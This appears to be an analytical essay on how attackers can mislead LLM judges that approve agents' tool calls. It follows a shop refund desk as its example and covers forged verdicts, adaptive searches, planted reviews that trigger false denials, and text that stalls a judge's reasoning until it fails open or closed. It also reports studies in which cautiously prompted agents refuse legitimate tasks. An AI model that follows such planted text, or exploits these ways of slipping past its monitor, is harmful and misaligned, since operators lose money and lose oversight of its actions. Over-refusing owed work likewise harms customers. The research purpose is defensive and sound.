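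Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 are classifiers from the same company, but they reacted in opposite ways. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two were trained. A model trained to find injections treats a remark about the text as a sign of an attack, while one trained to recognise harmful content may accept the remark as an innocent explanation. The general models also differed widely, from 15% to 56% on the motive sentence and from 8% to 33% on the forged verdicts. A shop that knows only that its judge is a prompted general model therefore knows little about how easily an attacker can mislead it, and has to test the particular model on its own task.

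### Which task is approving a tool call like?

Li and colleagues distinguish *rule-based* tasks from *judgment-based* ones. In a rule-based task, the answer depends on whether the text matches something on a list, such as a kind of harmful request or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. In a judgment-based task, the judge has to weigh several cues together because no single cue decides the answer. To identify phishing, for example, it has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone.

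This would explain why forged verdicts worked only on phishing. When a message plainly asks for help with a crime, a field that calls it safe contradicts the message itself, but when an email is only a little odd, the field is one more piece of evidence and may outweigh the rest. The judge's logit gap starts closer to zero in the unclear case.

The evidence for this explanation is thin because phishing was the only judgment-based task. Some of the reversal could also come from phishing's easier threshold. A phishing email only had to score below 0.5 on one question, while a message had to score below 0.35 on each of four questions about harm to pass moderation. Li and colleagues note that their conclusion about judgment-based tasks rests on one collection of emails, all in English.

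Approving a tool call can be either kind of task. Checking whether a refund exceeds the price paid means applying a rule, which ordinary code can do. The judge has to decide whether the complaint, the receipt and the note together justify the refund, which is much more like judging an email.

Coding agents raise both kinds of question too. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Comparing the request with the role is close to applying a rule. Deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server takes judgment. When Anthropic examined overeager actions that its classifier had missed, it found that most involved a misjudgment about consent.

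An operator can sometimes replace a judgment with a rule by giving the classifier a relevant fact. For example, uploading code can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. If the operator specifies whether the destination is public, the classifier has to infer much less from the wording of the request.

The phishing results are therefore the better guide to how easily a judge of tool calls can be misled, particularly when the judge sees few reliable facts. They may still overstate the risk for a well-designed refund desk, because a stranger writes an entire phishing email, whereas a tool call can come with a policy and an order record that the customer can't alter.

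### Injection detection and routing

Li and colleagues' other two tasks seem closer to tool calls, and the results look much better. On injection detection, Jev and the general models caught 95% to 98% of the injections without flagging any clean tool output. The classifiers did far worse. Llama Guard 3 caught 30%, since its categories cover harmful content and not hidden instructions. Prompt Guard 2 would have caught none at the standard threshold. With a lower threshold, the larger version caught 64% and the smaller one 11%.

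High detection rates on this task do not show that a judge is safe from injection. The injections came from InjecAgent, whose texts target agents, and the judge had been told to look for them. A customer trying to mislead a refund judge could instead write what looks like an ordinary claim about a kettle.

On routing, no system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. This fits the 1.8% rate that Wu and Lim found for Jev in *Decision Hijacking*. Adding irrelevant options, up to 32 in all, did not make the attack work. But Jev's average probability for the attacker's action rose by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise for any general model. Li and colleagues cannot tell whether Jev is easier to sway or just more sensitive to small differences when a probability is near zero.

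The routing question was also easier than the one a judge faces. It put the attacker's action next to the action the user had asked for, so the judge only had to pick the one that matched the request. At the refund desk, the agent proposes a single call for 400 euros, and the judge has no other action to compare it with. By then, the attack on the agent has succeeded, and the attacker may have written the text for the judge as well.

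### Why a fixed set of attacks understates the risk

Most of these rates come from texts that Li and colleagues wrote before they saw how each judge would react. Such a *static* test gives every variant equal weight, but an attacker needs only the one that works best. A test of Jev on phishing with only false claims of authority would have produced success rates of 3% to 5%, while an attacker could have reached 29% with false verdicts.

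Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search on moderation, using the 50 flagged requests that were closest to passing. The search drew on nine prepared phrases and made at most eight queries per request. It succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra. If the two judges were equally robust, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six, so Li and colleagues do not claim that Jev resists the search better.

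When the search had access only to the judges' decisions, not their probabilities, it succeeded on 4 of 50 requests against Jev and 14 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. A gap that wide would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. But most of the phrases came from attacks that already worked on general models, which gave Jev an advantage. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with phrases developed against Jev.

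Hiding the probabilities did not lower the success rate here, but it raised the median number of queries in a successful attack on Jev from four to six. A faster judge also helps an attacker. The full search took about 200 seconds and cost five cents against Jev, but took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra.

A determined attacker can make far more than eight queries, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The 14 researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose a method to suit each defence, ran automated searches with large computing budgets, and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against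 most of them.

One of these defences, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. On the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with attacks adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, four of which were filters that scan text for injections, including Meta's Prompt Guard. Their automated search for attacks had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override anything and read like routine office policy. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, though the researchers still think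 filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

These rates do not carry over directly to a judge of tool calls. A filter has to recognise hostile text, while a judge also sees the action that the text led to and can deny it even if the text looks innocent. Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, and an attacker such as a dishonest customer will not usually have a research laboratory's budget. Still, the comparison shows that a near-zero rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that the same defence will withstand a determined attack.

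They give two reasons for this. Public collections of attacks are small, and developers often build or train their defences on examples from them, so a defence may do well because it has learned those examples. Real attackers also invent new methods, which no existing collection can contain. A failed attempt to break a defence is therefore weaker evidence of its strength when the attacker put less effort into it.

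### The zero for Claude Code's auto mode

Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attack on Claude Code's auto mode in 72 scenarios, but these were also a fixed set. According to Anthropic, the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the published comparison, so every model compared faced attacks developed for a different one. This makes the comparison fair, but it means nobody had revised the attacks after seeing how auto mode responded to them.

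The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This result holds only with auto mode switched on. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that his attacks succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in contrast to the 0% reported for Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried each of three variants only five times and described the results as representative of a motivated attack but "not comprehensive". Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

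Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that both results can be true, because the 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's attack. The two figures also measure somewhat different things. Willison (2026) at first treated the report as prompt injection but later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic case, since the model never followed instructions from the attacker. A judge that recognised every injected instruction could still have let the attack through.

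Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and told him that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrases the company as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Rehberger thinks this does not fit with advertising a 0% success rate. Crosley considers the reply honest but agrees that Anthropic should not have presented the 0% rate as a property of the product.

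Rehberger also saw the classifier block an action it should have allowed. In a few runs, Claude detected that something had gone wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, denied the command to end it.

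## Can an attacker make the judge block legitimate actions?

In Rehberger's tests, auto mode mistakenly blocked Claude's command to end a harmful program. An attacker can cause such false denials on purpose, and doing so at the refund desk may take very little effort.

Suppose a rival shop posts a review of the kettle that contains a crude order to AI systems to approve every refund. Later, a customer whose kettle arrived cracked asks for her 40 euros back. To support her claim, the agent quotes some complaints from the product page in the note, including the rival's review. The judge sees an obvious injection in the refund call and denies the call.

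The judge denied the refund because it correctly found an injection in the note. The rival's text deceived no one, but the denial is still wrong because the shop owes the customer 40 euros. An agent that spots the injection can cause the same result, for example by quoting the suspicious review in the note as a warning to the accounts department.

A subtler review could claim that the payment provider has frozen refunds for this kettle during a fraud investigation. This version does have to deceive the judge, but it looks like information about the case and contains little that an injection filter would detect.

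The rival gains when the shop's customers can't get refunds. A dismissed employee might only want to harm the shop. A thief may gain the most. If staff tire of false denials and switch the judge off, he can claim the 400 euros without getting past it.

### Why a denial may be easier to cause than an approval

The way operators build judges suggests that attackers can cause false denials more easily than false approvals, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

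A high threshold for approval makes it easier for an attacker to get legitimate actions blocked. If the shop requires a 95% probability of "allow", the logit gap *F* must be about −2.9 or lower. If *F* is −4 for the honest refund and 2 for the 400-euro one, hostile text has to raise *F* by only about 1.1 to get the honest refund denied, but has to lower it by about 4.9 to get the harmful one allowed. An instruction to err on the side of blocking, like the one in the first stage of Claude Code's classifier, has a similar effect. If the system fails closed, the attacker only has to confuse the judge to get an action blocked.

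The attacker also needs less from the agent to block a legitimate refund than to steal 400 euros. He only needs the agent to copy his text into a call it was going to make anyway, whereas to steal the money he has to steer the agent into proposing a refund that the shop does not owe.

Adding checks makes it harder for harmful calls to get through, but it also helps an attacker who wants legitimate calls blocked, because any one check can block a call. If three independent filters each react to the review 30% of the time, at least one reacts 66% of the time. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how much guardrails contribute to a system's refusals. It recommends a guardrail that reads images as well as text, but warns that the wider coverage refuses more benign traffic and so gives an attacker more chances to deny service.

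A second stage that reasons may undo much of this, because Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. In Anthropic's test on ordinary traffic, the second stage upheld about 4.7% of the first stage's false alarms. If it did equally well under attack, text that set off the first stage every time would raise the false-denial rate only from 0.4% to 4.7%. If the second stage can see the order record, it can determine that the record supports the refund, whatever the note says.

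But nobody wrote those ordinary calls to look like attacks, so the second stage may uphold far more than 4.7% of the denials that an attacker provokes. Reasoning also can't help if the shop's policy tells the judge to deny any call that contains an injection, because the judge would be following the policy correctly when it denied the legitimate refund again.

### How caution changes the result

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether telling a model to be cautious makes it easier for an attacker to stop it. The models were agents that decided for themselves whether to act, with no separate judge. Each of the 51 tasks had a clean version and a version with a fabricated notice that compliance staff had put the matter on hold. The notice appeared in text that an outsider could write. The official records still permitted the action, so the agent should have completed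 both versions.

Xiao counted the tasks that an agent completed in the clean version but failed when the notice was present:

| Agent's model | Usual prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash resisted the notices best with its usual prompt and worst with the cautious one. It completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so an operator who tested only clean tasks would have seen no drawback to the cautious prompt. The rise for GPT-5.4 was smaller partly because the cautious prompt also reduced its completion of clean tasks from 88% to 71%, and Xiao counted an attack as successful only on tasks that the model completed without the notice.

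These results support the idea that an instruction to err towards blocking makes false denials easier to cause. A judge might be affected more than an agent, because it has no task to finish, or less, because its only job is to weigh such claims. The effect on agents also varied with the kind of work. On 16 publishing tasks, the cautious prompt raised the rate from 25% to 75% for DeepSeek and left it at 44% for GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from one run per task.

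The wording of a warning can matter more than its content. On seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either as an urgent warning or as plain facts. The hold was part of the task, so the right response was to stop in both cases. DeepSeek stopped every time for the warning and never for the facts. The other two models leaned the same way, but with seven tasks the difference could be chance, and it did not reappear consistently in the publishing tasks. If a judge reacts like DeepSeek, an attacker who imitates an official warning may get it to block honest refunds, and the judge may miss a real problem that is stated plainly.

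Agents completed more tasks when Xiao told them to compare any warning with the official records before stopping, and labelled each source with how far to trust it. On 15 document tasks with a false notice, completion rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini, 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4, compared with the cautious prompt. On the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied the labels, so an operator would have to build software that produces reliable ones.

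A judge at the refund desk could make the same check if it could read the shop's own list of frozen refunds, but a judge that sees only the policy and the call has nothing to compare the claim with. The shop can also keep the planted text from reaching the agent. In 12 of the 63 tasks that Xiao first considered, the tools did not return the field that held the planted notice, so the agent never read it.

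### Strings that set off a filter

Researchers demonstrated the attack on safety filters before anyone tried it on agents. In an early study, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) attacked filters that decide whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. The attacker tampers with the template that the user's software wraps around each request, so that it adds a short string the attacker chose to everything the user sends. The requests are all harmless questions about subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the filter should still accept them.

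Strings of about 40 characters, found with access to the filter's weights, made Llama Guard 3 reject 98.8% of safe requests when placed at the end of the request and 83.5% when placed at a random position. With openly toxic words banned from the string, the rejection rate for strings at the end was still 97.6%. Meta's newer filters did worse than its older ones. With the string at a random position, the original Llama Guard rejected 53.5% of safe requests and Llama Guard 2 rejected 79.6%.

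The attack was much weaker on larger general models. An attacker who could only send requests and read the replies got 85.1% of safe requests rejected by Llama Guard 3, 52.7% by GPT-3.5 and 15.5% by GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases but on GPT-4o in 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chains of reasoning protect models such as GPT-4o, but they did not test this. GPT-4o can answer without writing out any reasoning, so its size or training may matter more.

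They also tried two existing defences, one that randomly alters the input and one that adds a protective prompt. Both made the attack less successful but also made the filter much less accurate. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones. Zhang and colleagues instead advise users to take standard precautions against software and phishing attacks, and to check the whole pipeline by hand if many of their requests fail.

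The study's attacker is better placed than the rival shop, which can only write a review and hope that the agent copies it. The filters look for harmful topics and do not compare an action with what somebody authorised. The study therefore shows that a small classifier can be very easy to push towards denial, but it gives no success rate for attacks on a general model that judges refunds. The attack worked best on short requests, which is still a warning for the refund desk because a refund call is short.

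In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of HiddenLayer, the company behind the attack on OpenAI's Guardrails, found that some short sequences of text push a filter's verdict in either direction. They trace the weakness to training data in which certain sequences appear mostly in attacks or mostly in harmless text, so the filter learns to treat the sequence itself as evidence. An attacker can use these sequences to hide an attack from the filter or to write a harmless message that the filter reports as an attack.

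There is less evidence for false alarms than for missed attacks. Schulz and Yeung show harmless, natural-looking sentences that one open-source injection classifier flagged, but do not report how often such sentences are flagged. Their test on Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to judge harmful content, covered only the opposite error, in which it let harmful requests through.

### Planted text that a model refuses to touch

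The strings in those two studies exploit quirks of a particular filter. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) instead used text that any safety-trained model should recognise as a request for something dangerous. They planted it in documents that a model searches before answering a question. When the model retrieved this text, it often refused to answer the user's harmless question.

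| Collection | Questions refused, range over eight models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65–97% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 25–69% | 25% |
| MS MARCO | 25–65% | 25% |

Suo and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered before the attack, and planted one text for each question. They also tried a version in which one text blocked several related questions. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model in either version.

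This comes close to the hostile kettle review, because the model's own safety training causes the refusal. But recognizing the planted text was not quite enough. The text also had to distract the model from the user's question, or the model would have ignored the text and answered. A judge that treats the presence of an injection as a reason to deny does not need to be distracted in this way. But the models in this test are several years old, and they were answering questions, not checking another model's actions.

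### Harmless words that look like an attack

Honest customers and programmers can set off a filter with their own words. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined which features of harmless text lead filters to reject it. They tested five injection filters on ordinary safe prompts and on 113 safe prompts that contained words common in attacks, then retested the 113 prompts with those words removed.

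| Filter | Ordinary safe prompts rejected | Safe prompts with attack-related words | The same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Lakera Guard's increase from 9.1% to 58.5% compares two different sets of prompts. The last two columns make a fairer comparison because only the words changed. There, the words account for about 11 percentage points for Lakera Guard, 30 for ProtectAI v2, and almost none for Deepset. Something else about the 113 prompts must have caused most of Lakera Guard's rejections. This weakens the paper's claim that single words drive the decisions, though a 30-point effect would still be useful to an attacker.

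The position of a question in the prompt also affected refusals. Li and colleagues gave models trained to resist injections two harmless questions in one prompt. On a general-knowledge test, a Llama 3 model trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, the same model refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. The trained model had learned from its training examples to associate text late in the prompt with attacks. A judge trained on similar examples could be more likely to treat a note as an attack if the note comes at the end of its input.

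General-purpose models show the same sensitivity to words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer systems. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. These models were deciding whether to help, not judging an agent's actions, but a judge with the same sensitivity would tend to block the commands a security team needs most. An attacker who broke into a system might then benefit from the judge without sending it any text.

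### Judges that read tool calls

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) is closer to the refund desk, because its language model checks each tool call before the software runs it. On a standard set of office tasks, the check blocked a few legitimate actions that resembled known attacks. For example, one user asked the agent to summarise an article from a company chat and send it to a colleague, which resembles an attack in the same set that posts the chat's messages to another channel. The check accepts calls by default, so even a judge that leans towards approval can block legitimate actions. But nobody was trying to cause these denials, and the resemblance to attacks is the researchers' own explanation, based on a handful of failures.

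In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li and colleagues deliberately tried to make the general models and Jev block harmless requests by adding a reassurance that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The three GLM models refused to pass 9% to 12% of the requests without the reassurance and 19% to 31% with it. For Jev and the two GPT models, the change was no larger than their normal variation.

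Text that fails to make a judge allow a harmful request can thus be used to try to make it block a legitimate one. On harmful requests, two of the forgeries that failed to get anything past Jev raised its estimate of a jailbreak attempt, by 0.15 and 0.10. Increases of that size could push a borderline legitimate request over the threshold, although Li and colleagues did not test that. They tried only one sentence on harmless requests, and Jev was moderating messages to a chatbot, not approving actions.

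No research paper appears to have measured how often an attacker can make a deployed judge of tool calls, such as Claude Code's classifier or Codex's reviewer, deny legitimate actions. A company may have run such a test without publishing it. Results so far suggest that the attack is easy against small filters, works inconsistently against general models, and is easier when the judge is told to be cautious. None of them provides a rate that an operator could use for a refund judge.

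### How a few denials become an outage

A single false denial affects only one refund unless the software has a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops the agent or calls a human after a set number of denials. Anthropic stops Claude Code after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and hands the decision to the user. If Claude Code is running unattended, the software ends the process instead. OpenAI's Codex counts denials within a single turn, which is the work it does in response to one message, and aborts the turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

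These rules limit how many times an attacker can try. In the earlier example, an attacker who reworded his note a hundred times had about a 90% chance of success, but with only three attempts he would have less than 7%. However, the breaker counts every denial, correct or not, so false denials trip it too.

How soon that happens depends on *p*, the chance that the judge denies a legitimate action. Let *E*ₖ be the average number of reviews before *k* denials occur in a row. Once there have been *k* − 1 in a row, the next review either completes the run, with probability *p*, or sends the count back to zero. Therefore

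$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p}.$$

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, three steps give

$$E_3 = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^3} = \frac{1-p^3}{p^3(1-p)}.$$

The limit of 20 denials in a session is simpler, since it takes 20/*p* reviews on average.

| Chance of a false denial | Reviews before 3 in a row | Reviews before 20 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Anthropic's rate without an attack) | 15.7 million | 5,000 |
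| 10% | 1,110 | 200 |
| 50% | 14 | 40 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 22 |

Without an attack, three false denials in a row would almost never happen, and only a very long session would reach 20 in total. If the judge denies 90% of legitimate requests, the agent stops almost immediately. The limit on total denials matters more until the rate reaches roughly 26%, after which the limit on consecutive denials matters more. Codex's other limit has a similar effect at moderate rates. The chance of ten or more denials in a given stretch of 50 reviews is about 2.5% if the judge denies 10% of legitimate requests, and about 56% if it denies 20%.

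The table assumes that denials are independent, but real ones usually are not. If the agent resubmits the same refund with the same note, a judge at low temperature will probably give the same verdict. The agent may also quote the same hostile review in successive kettle refunds.

Suppose that 1 refund in 100 includes the rival's text. The judge denies such a call 90% of the time, and the agent resubmits it unchanged until the judge allows it or the breaker trips. If there are no other false denials, the judge denies about 2.4% of the calls it reviews. At that rate, the formula for independent denials predicts three denials in a row after about 74,000 reviews. But each affected refund has a 73% chance of being denied three times in a row, so the first run should come after about 140 reviews. An attack can therefore stop the agent every day even when the average denial rate is too low to reveal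 it.

The damage also depends on how the shop divides the work. If one unattended process handles the whole refund queue, a single poisoned note can end it and leave every later customer waiting. If each customer has a separate session, the breaker stops only the one with the note. Codex's per-turn limit contains the damage similarly, as long as the operator does not put a whole day's work into one turn.

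### When a false denial does little harm

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the software gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way to finish the task. According to Anthropic, a false denial then leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way. For example, an agent blocked from deleting old branches could list them for the programmer to delete, which may suit the programmer just as well.

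At the refund desk, the agent could drop the quoted reviews and write that the kettle arrived cracked. If the hostile text caused the denial, the new call should pass. But the agent needs the reason for the denial, which a bare "deny" does not give. A fuller explanation would help an honest agent recover, but it could also help an attacker who controls the agent. *FORK* (2026), a paper on guardrails against attackers who read every refusal, lists blocking attacks, safe recovery and limited disclosure among a guardrail's aims. Its instructions for improving the guardrail add that "rejecting broadly is not a successful defense".

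The instructions that accompany a denial can also keep an agent from completing a legitimate action. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround after a denial, and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user. This is sensible for a command that would upload passwords, but the customer with the cracked kettle is owed her 40 euros, and no safer alternative would get them to her. An obedient agent might treat the rewritten note as a forbidden workaround and give up.

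A person can then step in. For example, a Codex user can ask the reviewer to reconsider any of up to ten recent denials. The shop would have to give this ability to its staff, not to the person in the chat, who may be the thief.

None of this helps much when the action is urgent. A refund can wait an hour for a staff member, but a command to stop a harmful program may be useless by then.

### When reviewers stop looking

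Human review limits the harm of false denials only if people have time for it. Suppose the shop gets 200 honest refund claims a day, and its staff check every claim that the judge does not pass. At the GLM models' rates in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the staff would have 18 to 24 honest claims to check each day without the attack, and 38 to 62 if the attacker could get his sentence into all 200. A rival who can post a review of only one kettle would affect fewer claims.

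The harmful claims also become harder to find. If the staff's queue contains 2 harmful claims and 20 honest ones, 1 in 11 deserves a refusal, but with 60 honest ones, only 1 in 31 does. Staff who repeatedly find that the judge was wrong will start to approve claims by habit. Schulz and Yeung warn of the same effect on security teams, who may overlook a real attack among many false alerts.

Anthropic's paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts than at the start of a session. No one has measured this effect under a deliberate attack, but a busy refund clerk could reach fifty cases in a day if an attacker filled the queue.

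The shop may also decide that the judge is too much trouble and switch it off, or exempt all refunds below some amount from review. OpenAI warns against the equivalent shortcut in Codex, where a user tired of denials allows every command that starts with a common program's name. It recommends narrow exceptions for specific safe commands, since a broad one can remove the boundary the reviewer was supposed to enforce. Anthropic goes further and, when a user turns on auto mode, suspends rules that it knows would allow almost any command, though it admits its list is incomplete.

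A thief could exploit this by planting text that causes false denials until the shop exempts small refunds from the judge, and then claiming many small refunds. He never has to find text that makes the judge approve a harmful call, because the judge no longer reviews small refunds.

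## Can an attacker stall the judge without changing its verdict?

The rival's review of the kettle can hurt the shop even if the judge allows every honest refund. If the review makes the judge reason for ten minutes before allowing the 40-euro refund, the customer waits ten minutes, and other customers may wait behind her.

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a judge that reasons before answering takes longer the more it writes. The delay is noticeable even without an attack. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.66 seconds per example for a guard that reasons and 0.07 seconds for one that doesn't. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for robots over whole tasks. Fixed rules added practically no delay, guards that made a single call to a small trained model added less than a second, and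 guards that reasoned with a general model added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

The agent can't run a tool call until the verdict arrives, so a task with thirty reviewed calls is delayed thirty times. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that, compared with no review, Codex's Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security".

Even without an attack, some small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 fall into a loop while reasoning and repeat themselves until they reach their token limit, according to *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026). *OverThink* (2025) deliberately caused something similar in general models by planting hard puzzles in the documents they read, and warns that users may pay for incomplete or empty answers. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) covers several later attacks of this kind.

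### Text that resembles the judge's own template

Zhou and colleagues attacked judges instead of general models. Their attacker can put text into a web page, file or message that the agent may later read. The attacker prepares the text on a judge they run and cannot see the target judge's instructions, weights or reasoning. At most, they notice that a request takes longer, times out or fails. The attack counts as a success if the verdict comes late, even if the judge denies the action.

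Zhou and colleagues tried six earlier methods, including OverThink, and none lengthened a judge's reasoning by more than 1.2 times. A puzzle like OverThink's is unrelated to the judge's task, so the judge treats it as more text to inspect. Their own attack uses text that fits the task. Most reasoning judges follow a template: they list the possible risks, assess each one, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. The attack text looks like a continuation of this template, so the judge works through it as if the operator had asked for the extra analysis.

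Measurements inside the model support this explanation. When the judge was caught in a loop, it gave about 9.6 times as much attention as usual to the headings in its own output. Its uncertainty about the next token halved, from 0.264 to 0.132 bits, because it was filling in a form it had copied.

Text prepared on one open model, TS-Guard-8B, made judges write between 13 and 63 times as much reasoning as they wrote for a harmless text of the same length. Zhou and colleagues say the text transferred to eight other models, but one of the eight is TS-Guard-8B itself, so it transferred to seven. They also call the increase "token amplification", although they counted characters.

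Judges with similar ratios can write very different amounts of text. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B had a fairly ordinary ratio of 26 and wrote more than 520,000 characters, because it writes a lot even when nobody attacks it. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 22 on the same benchmark and wrote about 18,000 characters. The comparison with the six earlier methods used only one judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

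### Four agents under attack

Zhou and colleagues then attacked judges inside four working agent systems. Two of their headline figures for peak "latency" are based on token counts, and the other two on time.

| System | Typical increase | Peak increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a coding agent | 25.9× tokens, with the text in a project's README file | 36.3× tokens |
| LangGraph, several cooperating agents | 8.0× delay, with the text in messages between agents | 148× delay |
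| BrowserGym, a web-browsing agent | 27.6× delay | 131× delay |
| OSWorld, a desktop agent | Not reported | 18.4× tokens, 14.4× delay |

In OpenHands, the agent's own model rates the risk of each tool call as it writes the call, so there is no separate judge. The OpenHands result doesn't carry over to Claude Code's auto mode, although Zhou and colleagues liken the two, because Anthropic's classifier is a separate model call that never receives the README file's contents. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the attack raises the time spent on checks from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. The 59-minute figure appears to come from multiplying the normal delay by the increase in tokens, which overstates the effect if part of the delay is fixed.

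The LangGraph peak was a single check that took 731 seconds, or about 12 minutes. The average increase was far smaller and varied by subject. Healthcare tasks used 12.3 times as many tokens on average, and legal tasks 1.3 times as many. Passing the text through other agents did not reliably weaken it. In one case, an agent reformatted the text, which lengthened the judge's reasoning from 135 characters to more than 20,000.

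In BrowserGym, the peak came from a checkout task on a test shop, which took the judge about 22 minutes instead of 10 seconds. The paper describes this as the time for one check, but the task had 15 steps, so the average was about 87 seconds per step. This task also accounted for more than half of the tokens the judge used across the ten tasks, so the averages depend heavily on it.

The OSWorld result is better evidence of the judge's strength than of its weakness. ShieldAgent, the judge in that test, had learned in training to stop after a short analysis, and Zhou and colleagues got the increase only by forcing it to keep writing. An attacker who can only plant text cannot do that. They conclude that such training makes a judge resistant to the attack, but they do not report how much delay the text causes when ShieldAgent can stop normally.

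### How one slow check delays other agents

A shop that runs many support agents will probably have them share a judge. If the judge handles one call at a time, every call that arrives during a 12-minute check has to wait.

Suppose calls arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and a check takes time *S*. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the judge starts on a call:

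$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda E[S])}.$$

Here *E* stands for an average. Because the formula averages the square of the checking time, a few very long checks can make the queue much longer while barely changing the average checking time. In the table, one call arrives every 20 seconds on average and a normal check takes 5 seconds.

| | Average check | Average wait before it starts |
|---|---|---|
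| No attack | 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 call in 200 takes 730 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 118 seconds |
| The same attack, with a 30-second limit per check | 5.1 seconds | 1 second |

A single poisoned refund in 200 thus makes everyone else wait about two minutes. Zhou and colleagues measured similar delays. In one setup, four LangGraph agents shared a judge that handled their calls one at a time, and one agent had read the hostile text. The other three waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the whole system got 23.3% less work done.

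Commercial services run many requests at once, which should reduce the waiting, but their capacity is limited. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) measured a guard on a single processor without any attack. Once the load reached 30 requests per second, the slowest 1% of checks took longer than the target of 100 milliseconds. An attack that multiplies the work per check would use up the capacity sooner.

### What to do when the time runs out

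Stopping the judge after a fixed time or number of tokens doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge that reasons before giving its verdict usually won't have reached one when it is cut off. The software then has to either allow the action (fail open), which lets a thief get his 400 euros by stalling the judge, or block it (fail closed), which lets a rival stop honest refunds the same way.

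Zhou and colleagues tried both policies in BrowserGym with a 30-second limit. When the software allowed actions after a timeout, 17 checks timed out. In the checkout task, 10 checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent submitted a payment that no judge had reviewed. When the software denied actions after a timeout, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. The agent completed 5 of the 10 tasks with no attack, 6 under attack when the software allowed actions after a timeout, and 3 when it denied them. With only ten tasks, those differences could be chance.

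They conclude that a time limit doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker wins whether the judge fails open or closed. This is too pessimistic for a shared judge. In the queue calculation, a 30-second limit almost removes the delay for customers whose calls contain no hostile text. If the judge fails closed, the attacker can still block the poisoned refund but no longer holds up the others.

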